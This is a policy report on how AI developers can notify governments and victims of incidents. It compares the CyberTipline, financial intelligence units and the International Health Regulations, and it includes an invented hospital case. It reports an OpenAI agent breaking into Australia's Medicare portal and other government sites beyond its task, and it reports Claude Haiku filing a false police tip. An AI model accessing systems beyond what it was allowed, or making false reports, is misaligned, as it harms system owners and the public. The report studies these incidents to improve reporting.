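The CyberTipline has received reports since 1998. A private American non-profit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), runs it with support from the Department of Justice. Under federal law (18 USC 2258A), American companies must report any suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking that they become aware of on their services. They have no duty to search for these. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

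The Stored Communications Act, the main American obstacle to sharing users' conversations, has an exception for reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Companies can therefore send NCMEC images and messages as well as account details. An AI clearing house would need a similar exception to receive users' conversations.

NCMEC's staff try to work out where the offence took place. They also label new files and use software to recognise images they have seen before, which spares analysts from viewing them again and lets them focus on abuse that may still be going on. Reports then go to police through a shared case-management system available in eight languages. NCMEC has partnerships with law enforcement in 170 countries and territories, and Interpol relays reports to some countries where NCMEC has no direct contact.

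In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of them and companies sent the rest. Users outside the United States accounted for 77%, or roughly 16 million, and US users for 9%. The other 14% had no known origin. More than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger.

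The American reporting duty has greatly helped police in other countries. Congress widened it in May 2024, through the REPORT Act, to cover trafficking and enticement. Between the first and second halves of that year, trafficking reports rose by 22% for the United States, 567% for Brazil, 1,186% for the Philippines and 7,900% for Vietnam, according to NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*. Some of those countries started from small numbers, and more reports do not mean more crime. But this is the best available evidence that a country can greatly increase the information others receive by changing what its companies must report at home.

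AI developers already use the system. OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 in the first half of 2024. Several reports can concern the same user or content, so these figures don't count offenders. In all, NCMEC received 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI. Amazon's AI services sent more than 1.1 million of these after finding suspected material in data for training models, and these reports contained nothing that would help police find an offender or a victim. More than 182,000 others involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. A further 133,000 contained too little information to classify, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*.

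NCMEC's reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI", but companies mean different things when they tick it, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. An AI clearing house would first need to define the boxes on its own form to produce usable totals.

### Too many reports

For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed people at platforms, at NCMEC and in American law enforcement. They found that officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports but had even more difficulty telling which ones mattered. Two reports may each show a user uploading one illegal image, and only an investigation will reveal that one of those users is abusing a child. Many companies send too little detail to help, and NCMEC has struggled to improve its technology quickly. American constitutional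 law also slows the process, because police may need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has viewed. An estimated 5% to 8% of American reports lead to an arrest.

Police abroad also need the reported conduct to be an offence under their own law. Germany's federal criminal police judged that only about half of the reports NCMEC sent them in 2024 described a crime under German law.

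Companies that fear a fine have good reason to report anything doubtful, and a few of them create most of the work of handling reports. Eight businesses sent 17 million reports in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026), and Senator Charles Grassley wrote to companies about the lack of usable data. More than a tenth of company reports gave NCMEC too little information to determine where the offence happened. NCMEC publishes the names of the companies that did this most often, and four of the twelve on the 2025 list were AI businesses: Amazon's AI services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. Amazon and xAI improved markedly in early 2026, so publishing a list may work even without a fine.

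The system also depends on companies choosing to scan, because a company that stops scanning has less to report, whatever American law requires. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* gives April 2026 as the end of voluntary detection in the EU.

Break-ins should be easier for a clearing house to handle than abuse images, because developers find far fewer of them. If it also accepted every violent or distressed conversation unfiltered, it would soon face a volume of reports like the CyberTipline's, but without the software that recognises known images.

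### Bank reports and outbreaks

Banks have a comparable duty to report suspicious transactions to a national financial intelligence unit, a state body that analyses the reports and gives the useful ones to the police. More than 170 of these units belong to the Egmont Group, founded in 1995, and exchange information over its secure network. A unit can share information with a foreign counterpart on request or on its own initiative. The recipient may use the information only for the agreed purpose and needs the sender's consent to pass it on. Members can lose access, as Nigeria's unit did in 2017 when the group suspended it, partly over its lack of independence and its handling of confidential information. The group readmitted the unit the following year, after Nigeria changed its law.

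The consent rule and the threat of suspension are sensible ways to control what police abroad do with a report, and an AI clearing house could copy them. But the exchange is poorly suited to warning victims, because it serves investigators, who usually want the suspect to know nothing, and no one has to tell the victim whose money is moving.

The International Health Regulations deal with the opposite difficulty, a government that would prefer its neighbours not to know. Under Article 11, the World Health Organization must send states, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a public health risk. If a state reported the information itself, the WHO normally withholds it from other states until it has declared an international emergency or confirmed international spread, until efforts to contain the disease are unlikely to succeed, or until travel and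 trade call for immediate controls. The WHO must consult the state concerned but doesn't need its permission. If the event is already public, the WHO may also publish its own account.

A written list of conditions for release would suit AI as well. A clearing house could keep the developer's name confidential at first, so that companies report early, then tell every state at risk once victims appeared in a second country. In the hospital case, that condition would already be met. An AI body would have less reason to consult the developer's government for long, because passwords can be used within minutes.

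### What companies tell one another

The exchange that the Frontier Model Forum runs for its member companies covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards);
- threats to the models, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to them;
- dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons, hacking and acting autonomously.

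A list of hospital passwords fits none of these well. Members may use what they receive only for purposes such as improving their safeguards, detecting threats, testing models and preparing for incidents. The permitted purposes do not include warning a victim or a foreign government. Each company remains free to notify others about what it found itself, so the exchange could still help indirectly if one member described an attacker's methods and another recognised them in its own logs.

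Governments don't routinely see what companies share with each other. In slides for an American standards workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum stated that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It also warns that companies will share less if joining a discussion triggers a duty to report. Lawmakers could address this by basing the duty on the event in the developer's logs, whether or not the developer has discussed it with a rival.

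The Forum's exchange may get a rival, also from industry. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported in August that the Open Secure AI Alliance planned a Shared AI Findings Exchange.

### Four routes for the hospitals' warning

A clearing house that copied the CyberTipline's usual routing would send the warning in the invented hospital case to the wrong country. NCMEC generally refers a report to the country where somebody uploaded the material, which makes sense when the offender may live near the child. In the hospital case, the same rule would send the file to X, the country in the account's registration, but nobody there needs help and the registered address may be false. An AI clearing house should send warnings to the countries where the victims are, and consider the user's country separately.

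NCMEC's partners are police forces, and a network spanning 170 countries and territories will include some forces that mistreat suspects. Z's police misuse personal data, so the clearing house would also need a second set of contacts, such as health ministries and hospital associations, and a rule against sending patients' details to anyone but their own hospital. The American embassy in Z might know whom to trust, but if Z hosted an American air base, the embassy might put good relations with Z's police first.

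A clearing house could combine reports better than anyone else. Suppose the intruder had moved to a rival's model after the developer closed the account, and had then broken into hospitals in a fourth country. Each developer would have seen part of the campaign, and only a body that received both reports could have connected them.

The developer should therefore call the hospitals and Y's CERT first, and send a copy of the notice to its home government and any clearing house on the same day, without waiting for an answer. The table compares the routes for a developer in the United States. The last row assumes a clearing house built like the CyberTipline.

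| Route | Speed | Reach | Legal ease | Risk of abuse | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to the victim or its government | Hours by telephone; days if an email lands in an unwatched inbox | Only victims the developer can identify and contact | Technical warnings are generally lawful; conversations mostly are not | The company may favour large markets, or tell a government that is itself the attacker | Unidentified victims; states where the company knows nobody |
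| National CERT | The same day if the team has staff on duty; otherwise uncertain | Most countries, but mainly for computer break-ins | As for any foreign government | Lower, unless the CERT belongs to a security ministry | Countries without a CERT; victims of violence, fraud or biological threats |
| Home government | Hours when lives are at stake; otherwise unpredictable | Almost every country, through embassies and intelligence links | Easiest, because conversations may go to US authorities in an emergency | High: officials may withhold a warning, trade it or exploit it | Rivals of the home state, and anyone it is attacking |
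| Clearing house | Fast for reports marked urgent; slow for the rest if volume is high | Potentially 170 countries and territories, and able to link several companies' reports | Needs a new statute, with an exception for users' conversations | One store of sensitive data; some police recipients may misuse it | Victims, if only the police receive reports; cases with no known location |

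## Writing, timing and receiving the notice

A notice sent by a sensible route can still arrive late or go unread. On 19 June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian Medicare portal, and the prime minister's office heard about it 92 days later. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice what its agent had done, and another 29 to tell the government. The message then took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's staff. A deadline that started when the developer discovered the breach would have shortened only the 29 days between discovery and notice.

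### The Medicare breach, day by day

Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, runs the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes totals of health spending and drug subsidies and is popular with researchers. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age arranged them into a timeline. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) adds dates from press reports and OpenAI.

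The breach happened between about 4am and 5am on Friday 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI had asked an experimental agent to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, and the agent had trouble finding the figures. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal and took both public and non-public data, without OpenAI or the Australian government noticing.

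OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by Wednesday 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. Its email reached Services Australia at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September. The email went to an address for members of the public to report security problems, and staff checked that address once a day. They found the email at 2.12pm on Friday, about 36 hours after it arrived. A daily check should have found it sooner, so Thursday's check either missed the email or took place before it arrived.

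On Monday 14 September, the agency's cybersecurity team began testing whether the weakness was real. Its head gave other executives "an initial heads-up". On Tuesday the testers confirmed the weakness, and Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, about it. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email.

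Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, and OpenAI briefed officials that day. Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) reports that, until then, Gallagher said, the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had been doing. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September after a phone call with Sam Altman. Government staff had been worrying that OpenAI would announce it first. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Altman earlier that month and says Altman did not mention the breach, though Altman may not have known about it.

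### What OpenAI wrote

*Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization* (Landymore, 2026) quotes most of the five-paragraph email. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" that it had found while reviewing its models' activity. It briefly explained how the model got in and what it did there, including reading parts of internal program files and settings and creating a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. It recommended that the team responsible investigate the vulnerability, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

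The notice was decent in some respects. It was short, named an affected page of the portal, and separated what the model had done from what OpenAI had ruled out, so an engineer could have started work from it.

But the email looked like a routine tip. Strangers write to such inboxes about weaknesses that nobody has exploited, and OpenAI used the same language to describe a weakness its own software had already exploited inside a government health service. OpenAI recommended fixing the flaw, but an agency in that position first needs to find out what the intruder did. It offered evidence instead of sending it, and nobody took up the offer for 12 days.

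The email also seems to have been wrong about credentials. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI's later public account lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Unless OpenAI corrected this at the briefing, for 18 days Services Australia had no reason to change those passwords.

OpenAI's agents had also accessed other Australian sites. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists four bodies in the federal government and two states. OpenAI told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September, and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The company says that the institute's case fell below its threshold for disclosure because the activity seemed consistent with public access, and that its models saw no individual's records at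 any of the four bodies. OpenAI apparently wrote to each body separately rather than to anyone responsible for the whole country, so for more than a week no official could see that the four cases had the same cause.

Experts have since questioned how serious the Medicare breach was. Journalists at The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined old versions of the portal and found that some of the agent's activity may have been ordinary use of a public website. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told them it was "still unclear" whether it amounted to a hack. Their analysis came before OpenAI published its fuller account. This kind of uncertainty justifies careful wording but is a poor reason to delay a notice, because the website's owner is in the best position to resolve it.

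### The complaint and the apology

Albanese complained about the delay and about OpenAI notifying the government through a generic address. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. The company said it had wanted to give agencies a full account once its investigation was complete. Smalley and Greig report that it conceded, "We should have shared preliminary findings sooner". White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised again to the parliamentary committee in October.

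The company also offered technical support, credits from a $1 billion fund and a local task force that it expected to finish its work by the end of the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the money as help with cyber defences. These are useful, but none would make the next notice arrive sooner. Australia's planned law may, since it is likely to require companies to report breaches.

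OpenAI deserves most of the blame for the delay. Responsibility for the inbox is less clear, because Services Australia had set up that address to receive security reports. The agency also has a security operations centre staffed around the clock. If the inbox had fed into that centre, somebody could have read the email before dawn on 10 September.

### Later notices, and a delay at home

OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations on a rolling basis. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the company's own account, says that the company began with cases over its usual threshold and with websites that its models had harmed in other ways. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), OpenAI also writes when it can't establish whether the information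 its models reached was meant to be public, so a notice does not always mean a break-in. The company expects to send more notices as its search continues.

That is a better approach than the one it took in August, because the recipient can resolve the doubt. OpenAI's framework for public disclosure, whose launch Fried and Sabin (2026) covered in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, also has reported targets of six and 12 business days. A foreign government can't rely on those targets for a notice of its own.

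A case in Philadelphia suggests that American AI companies can be slow to notify authorities at home too, so a late notice to Australia, for example, may not mean that they put foreigners last. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it ended up marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, although no translation or diplomatic contact was needed. The police called the delay "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

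In both cases, part of the delay was the time the company took to notice what its model had done. One domestic case isn't enough to show that foreign governments get equal treatment, but a rule that covered only foreign notices would miss part of the problem.

### Reporting in stages

Under the EU's NIS 2 Directive, hospitals and other organisations don't have to choose between a fast report and a full one, because Article 23 splits the report into three stages:

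- **Within 24 hours** of becoming aware of the incident, the organisation sends an early warning. It states whether the organisation suspects unlawful or malicious acts and whether other countries could feel the effects.
- **Within 72 hours** of becoming aware, it sends a notification with a first assessment of severity and impact, plus any technical traces that others can search for.
- **Within one month** of that notification, it sends a final report on the likely cause, the remedies and any effects across borders. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead, and the final report follows within a month of its handling the incident.

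The national team or authority must reply to the early warning, within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the organisation asks for it. According to the directive's preamble, reporting should not take people away from dealing with the incident, which is why the first report requires so little information.

The Medicare case shows why an early, incomplete notice can be more useful than a complete, late one. On 13 August OpenAI could have written that one of its models had reached non-public parts of the portal on 19 June and that it did not yet know everything the model had done, and given a contact number. Services Australia could then have taken the portal offline. Instead, for 29 days OpenAI knew about a weakness in the portal that Services Australia didn't know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

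A late notice may also arrive after evidence has been deleted. If an agency kept its server logs for 60 days, it would have deleted the logs for 19 June on 18 August. A notice on 13 August would have let it check OpenAI's account against its own logs, but a notice on 10 September would have come too late. The agency can also answer questions that the developer can't, such as whether a certain file is secret.

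The best argument for waiting is accuracy, because an early notice may be wrong and a worried agency may shut down a service that people need. But OpenAI waited four weeks and still appears to have got the point about credentials wrong. A staged system allows for mistakes in early reports and gives the sender a chance to correct them.

Staged reporting makes more work for both sides, because the developer writes three reports instead of one and the recipient has to match them up. A company could also send two lines on the first day and then stall, so the deadline for the final report matters as much as the first deadline. Lawyers will resist putting uncertain statements in writing unless the reports are protected.

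### When Australia would have heard

The table shows when OpenAI would have had to tell Australia about the Medicare breach under several deadlines, none of which actually required it to do so. The first column of dates counts from the breach, and the second from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have discovered it. Business days exclude weekends but not public holidays.

| Deadline | Counting from the breach on 19 June | Counting from discovery by 12 August |
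|---|---|---|
| India's cyber-incident rules: 6 hours | 19 June | 12 August |
| NIS 2 early warning: 24 hours | 20 June | 13 August |
| NIS 2 notification, New York's law, or the health regulations' two steps together: 72 hours | 22 June | 15 August |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach: 5 days | 24 June | 17 August |
| OpenAI's shorter target: 6 business days | 29 June | 20 August |
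| California's law: 15 days | 4 July | 27 August |
| OpenAI's longer target: 12 business days | 7 July | 28 August |
| NIS 2 final report: one month after the notification | 22 July | 15 September |
| **What OpenAI did** | **10 September, 83 days later** | **10 September, 29 days later** |

Even under California's deadline, the slowest legal deadline for a first report, the news would have arrived two weeks earlier. The choice between the two columns makes a difference of 54 days, compared with 15 days for the choice between the six-hour and 15-day rules. A legislator who argues at length over a 24-hour or 72-hour deadline may therefore be working on the smaller problem.

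Yet under the laws in the table, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the event. The same is true of the EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, as Constantin notes. To close the gap between the two columns, a law could also require developers to review, within a fixed time, perhaps a few days, the activity of any agent that can reach the internet. This seems feasible, since OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff for urgent review, according to Smalley and Greig. If so, OpenAI could now meet the dates in the first column.

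Business days are a poor unit for setting how soon a company should report a break-in. Under a target of six business days, a company that discovered a break-in on a Friday would have until the Monday ten days later to report it, and the intruder could work through both weekends. Business days are more reasonable for reporting odd behaviour that puts nobody at risk.

### What a notice should contain

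The people who open a notice may never have heard of the developer, may speak another language and may be alone on a night shift. They need to learn in the first two lines that something has happened and that they have to act. A good notice contains:

1. a subject line that names the event, such as "break-in at your booking system", and not just a weakness;
2. the sender's name, a telephone number with somebody on duty, and a way to check both;
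3. the organisations and systems involved;
4. the first and last known times of access, with the time zone;
5. what the intruder or the model did and took;
6. whether the way in may still be open;
7. what the recipient should do first;
8. what the developer does not know, and how sure it is of the rest;
9. what the developer has done, including whether it has closed the account and how long it will keep the logs;
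10. whom else it has told, how widely the recipient may share the notice, and when the developer plans to go public;
11. a case number and the time of the next update.

OpenAI's email covered the third and fifth items and part of the eighth. Including the tenth would have kept Australian officials from worrying that a blog post would catch them unprepared.

On the first day, a developer may be able to fill in only half of the list, but it should always be able to give its identity, the first action to take and the time of the next update. If legislators turn the list into a form, they should allow "not known yet" in every other field, because a form that rejects blanks encourages staff to wait until they can complete it.

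A first notice should leave out patients' details, the account holder's name and quotations from conversations. These raise the legal and human-rights problems discussed earlier, and the recipient can begin repairs without them. A notice should also have no links or attachments, since criminals use both to get into networks and careful staff will refuse to open them. If the developer later finds a mistake, it should send a correction, marked as one, to everyone who received the original.

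### What the receiving state needs

Before the first notice arrives, a government that expects notices needs a contact point that somebody watches, a way to verify the sender, and a list of whom to call next. Services Australia had a published address but did not monitor it constantly. The International Health Regulations require each state's contact point to be reachable at all times, and a duty on AI developers would work poorly without the same requirement on governments. A country that can't staff a desk at night could share one with its neighbours, or route calls to a police or health line that already operates at night.

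Recipients need to verify notices because anyone could write to a hospital as "the OpenAI Security Team" and persuade it to switch off its booking system or hand over passwords. Staff who fear a trick also set genuine notices aside. The simplest protection is for each developer to give the contact point its duty number and the addresses it writes from in advance. An officer who receives a notice then calls that number instead of the one in the message. If the developer hasn't shared these details, the officer can use a number from its official website.

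The call list should set out whom to phone for each kind of event and how soon. For a break-in at a federal agency, the officer might phone the signals directorate within the hour and the minister's office the same day. The list should also cover state governments, since two of the four Australian cases involved them. It should include an instruction to call first and check afterwards. Services Australia spent until Tuesday confirming that the weakness was real, when it could have phoned the directorate on Friday afternoon with a warning that might prove false. The officer also needs authority to make these calls without asking a superior, and many of the health contact points that Anema and colleagues surveyed lacked it.

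Someone also has to reply, so that the developer knows whether to try another channel. The reply can be one line with a case number and a name. Services Australia sent its questions to OpenAI 12 days after the email, and could have sent them with such a reply.

The United Nations already runs a global directory of contact points for cyber incidents that could serve as a model. Member states agreed to create it in 2023, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs opened it in May 2024. More than 100 states have joined. Each can name a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both, so a warning about a serious attack can reach the foreign ministry and the engineers at the same time. UN staff also send periodic test messages to check that the contacts still work. Regular tests might have revealed that a message to Services Australia's inbox could go unread for a day and a half.

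The directory is for governments, so AI developers have no access to it. It is also voluntary and deals only with cyber incidents, so a developer worried about a planned shooting or a search for nerve agents would need other contacts. A directory for AI incidents could copy the paired contacts and the tests, list separate numbers for cyber attacks, violence and biological threats, and give vetted developers access. Publishing the entire list would invite spam and forged notices, but governments could publish a single general number for smaller developers and anyone else who finds evidence of harm.

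Australia's preparations since the breach include a stocktake of old computer systems, which the Department of Home Affairs ordered agencies to carry out. The stocktake may prevent some break-ins, but it doesn't ensure that someone reads an agency's inbox at night.

### A first notice for the hospitals in Y

In the invented hospital case, 31,000 of the 40,000 stolen patient logins belong to the eight hospitals in Y. The developer has phoned the duty desk of Y's CERT and sends this message while the officer is still on the line.

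> Subject: Break-ins at eight hospitals in Y. Please act today.
>
> TLP:AMBER. Case 2291. Sent 3 March, 09:40 UTC.
>
> We are an AI company in San Francisco. Somebody used our model to break into the online booking systems of the eight hospitals named at the end of this message.
>
> What we know: the intruder logged in with valid passwords between 27 February and 2 March, and obtained login details for about 31,000 patients. Two hospitals have confirmed the break-in from their own records.
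>
> What we do not know: whether the intruder still has access, has passed on the passwords or has other targets. For the other six hospitals we have only our model's record, which may be wrong.
>
> What to do first: ask the hospitals to reset all patient passwords, close open sessions and keep their server logs from 20 February onwards.
>
> What we have done: we closed the account on 2 March and will keep its records for a year. We are phoning each hospital today and will give each one its own list of affected accounts. The intruder also attacked hospitals in another country, and we are contacting them separately.
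>
> This message does not identify the account holder. Your police can request our records through legal channels with the case number above.
>
> To check that this message is genuine, call the number you already hold for us. We will never ask you for a password.
>
> Next update: 4 March, 09:00 UTC, or sooner if the intruder returns. We will not publish anything before 17 March and will tell you first.
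>
> Hospitals: [eight names and the web addresses of their booking systems]

An officer can read this in about two minutes and start phoning. The developer says it has confirmed only two of the eight break-ins, so the CERT knows where to look first. Waiting to confirm the other six would leave the passwords in use. The web addresses should appear as plain text so that nobody can click them. The message does not name Z because Y's officers don't need to know which country it is and might mention it to someone who would tell Z's police.

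The 4 March update can report which hospitals have replied. By 6 March, 72 hours after the first notice, the developer should assess how serious the break-ins were and list the attacking servers, so that other hospitals in Y can search their own records. The final report, due by 6 April, should explain how the intruder got past the developer's safeguards and what the developer has changed.

For Z, someone who speaks the local language can phone each hospital with the same facts, limited to that hospital's own systems and accounts. The caller should offer a way to verify the call before asking the hospital to do anything. They should also agree on a time for a second call, which the hospital may need more than the first if it has no engineer on duty.

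## Why duties to notify are broken, and what improves compliance

The International Health Regulations (IHR) have long required governments to report certain outbreaks of disease, but governments have often reported late or not at all. A country that reports an outbreak can lose trade and visitors, and an official who reports one can lose their career. A developer that reveals what its model did faces similar losses, so the IHR's record is good evidence of how a duty on developers might work.

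### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

| Outbreak | Local health officials first heard of it | A government informed the WHO | The WHO raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | Mid-December 2002 | About 7 February 2003 | 15 March 2003 (global warning) |
| Ebola in West Africa | 24 January 2014 | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 (international emergency) |
| COVID-19 | 27 December 2019 | 3 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 (international emergency) |

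The earliest known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong, China, in mid-November 2002. By 27 January, experts from the province and the Ministry of Health had written a report on the unknown disease. They marked it "top secret", so only the most senior provincial health officials could open it, and none of them was available for three days, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). The province then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most health workers were away for the Chinese New Year. Any outbreak that the ministry had not yet announced was a state secret, and a doctor or journalist who spoke out risked prosecution. The secrecy also kept the report from Hong Kong.

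In late February 2003, a doctor from Guangdong who had SARS spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people on his floor. By May there were 7,000 cases in 30 countries, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007). *China Confronts 'New World Order'* points out that China had no international legal obligation to report SARS, because the International Health Regulations then covered only a few named diseases. The outbreak was a main reason states accepted a much broader reporting duty in 2005.

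By 2014 that duty was in force, and Guinea and Liberia did notify the WHO of Ebola. The WHO then took about five months to declare an emergency, according to ITIJ's *Global response to Ebola was 'too slow'*. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which the WHO appointed, called the delay unjustifiable. The panel had earlier admitted it didn't know why warnings between May and July 2014 had not led to an adequate response (Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015)). More than 11,000 people died, and the duty to notify did little for them because the WHO didn't act on the notices in time.

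A hospital doctor in Wuhan reported unusual pneumonia cases, later identified as COVID-19, to local health officials on 27 December 2019. Four days later the WHO's office in China found a notice about the cases on the city health commission's website. The WHO asked the government for details on 1 and 2 January 2020 and received an answer on 3 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf reviewed the response for the WHO's member states. It concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one. It also concluded that many governments then wasted February waiting to see what would happen.

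### Where the time goes

In most outbreaks, detecting the disease takes longer than reporting it. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* covers 134 health events in Liberia between January 2024 and June 2025. Health workers detected 71% of the events within seven days, although one took 69 days. They reported 98% to the responsible health authorities within a day of detection. They completed the early response to 59% within seven days, and met all three targets for 43%.

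*Rumors of disease in the global village*, an older study of how the WHO checked outbreak reports between 1997 and 1999, found a similar pattern internationally. Median delays were 20 to 35 days for yellow fever and plague, and more than 50 days for meningococcal disease and acute respiratory syndrome. Yet the WHO verified most reports within a few days, and usually verified important ones in less than 48 hours. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* predicted that local and regional health offices would affect reporting speed more than the national government's message to the WHO would. OpenAI's delay over the Australian Medicare portal fits this pattern, since up to 54 of the 83 days passed before the company noticed the breach.

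Detection can improve. In 2020, Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, detected 16% of events within a week of their start, and in 2022 it detected 41%, according to *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC*. The share it verified with an official source within 24 hours rose from 22% to 71%. But in 2022 it began a response within a week of notification for only 12% of events.

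Most figures of this kind come from the health authorities whose performance they measure. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, a survey of outbreaks in the WHO's African region in 2024, relied on a questionnaire that ministries filled in, and it lists the lack of systematic independent checks as a limitation. An outbreak that a ministry hid would not appear in its answers. Developers' own figures on how fast they report have the same weakness.

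### Why governments stay silent

During SARS, Guangdong's government considered how publicity would affect the local economy. National leaders were preparing for the annual session of parliament in March, when a new government would take office. Lower-level officials feared that any mishap in their area would keep them from being promoted, so they sent their superiors reports that made them look good. Beijing's city authorities hid the scale of the epidemic from both the public and the Communist Party's leaders. On 2 April the premier chaired a cabinet meeting that relied on a Health Ministry briefing to declare SARS under "effective control".

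The Institute of Medicine adds that officials anywhere would face a similar choice between public health and the economy. Other governments make the choice harder when they restrict travel. The IHR limit travel measures that go beyond the WHO's advice without good scientific grounds, but nearly a quarter of member states imposed such measures during the Ebola outbreak, which hurt the countries that had reported the disease.

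The same thing happened after South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Scientists there and in Botswana had found it by sequencing patients' samples. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, before the WHO had named the variant Omicron, and the United States and the EU soon imposed their own restrictions. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa's report. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for good science. Any health ministry that found a new variant could see that reporting it might lead to travel bans.

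*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models a government's decision whether to report an outbreak as a signalling game, in which one side knows something that the other must infer from its behaviour. The government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. Reporting it may bring medical help but reduce trade. Staying silent may preserve trade but makes a widespread epidemic more likely.

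As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose that reporting an outbreak would cost a country $500 million in trade and bring $100 million in help, a net loss of $400 million. Staying silent carries a 30% risk of an epidemic that would cost $1 billion, an expected loss of $300 million. A government that counts only money stays silent. Now suppose its trading partners suspect that countries that report nothing are missing outbreaks, and already restrict trade with them, which costs this country $200 million. The expected loss from silence is now $500 million, more than the $400 million loss from reporting, so the government reports.

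Malani and Laxminarayan therefore find that some sanctions encourage reporting. Restrictions on a country that reports make silence more attractive, while restrictions based on fear of an undetected outbreak make it less attractive. They also find that better detection technology may not lead to more disclosure, because a truthful report then loses the country more trade. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* adds that incentives affect how hard a country looks for outbreaks, since a government that gains by reporting has more reason to pay for surveillance.

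Some evidence from Africa supports the model. After a meningitis outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and countries that reported meningitis risked extra scrutiny of their pilgrims. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied 54 African countries and found that, relative to the earlier trend, an additional 5% of them stopped reporting cases each year. The drop in reporting was smaller and less certain when compared with measles reporting over the same period. It was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries where the disease is common, because a country inside the belt could not credibly claim to have no cases.

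### Enforcement without sanctions

The WHO cannot fine a government, so the IHR depend on making it hard for states to stay silent. Under Article 9, the WHO may use reports from other sources, such as newspapers, doctors or foreign governments, but it must consult the state concerned before acting on them. A state that finds evidence, such as an infected traveller, of a risk outside its own territory must also tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. This duty fits a developer that sees harm abroad better than the main duty does.

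Article 10 lets the WHO ask a state to verify a report, and the state has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide the information it has. If the state then refuses the WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states. A government that stays silent therefore risks having others report the event first.

Governments answer most of these requests, though not always on time. In the Western Pacific, *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* counted 13 requests between 2006 and 2017 and found evidence of a reply within 24 hours for 8 of them. PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, sent 22 requests between July 2023 and March 2024 and obtained verification for 19, according to its *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024). Venezuela answered none of the three it received.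 WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reports that delays in both notification and verification continued in 2023, and that only half the contact points updated their details that year.

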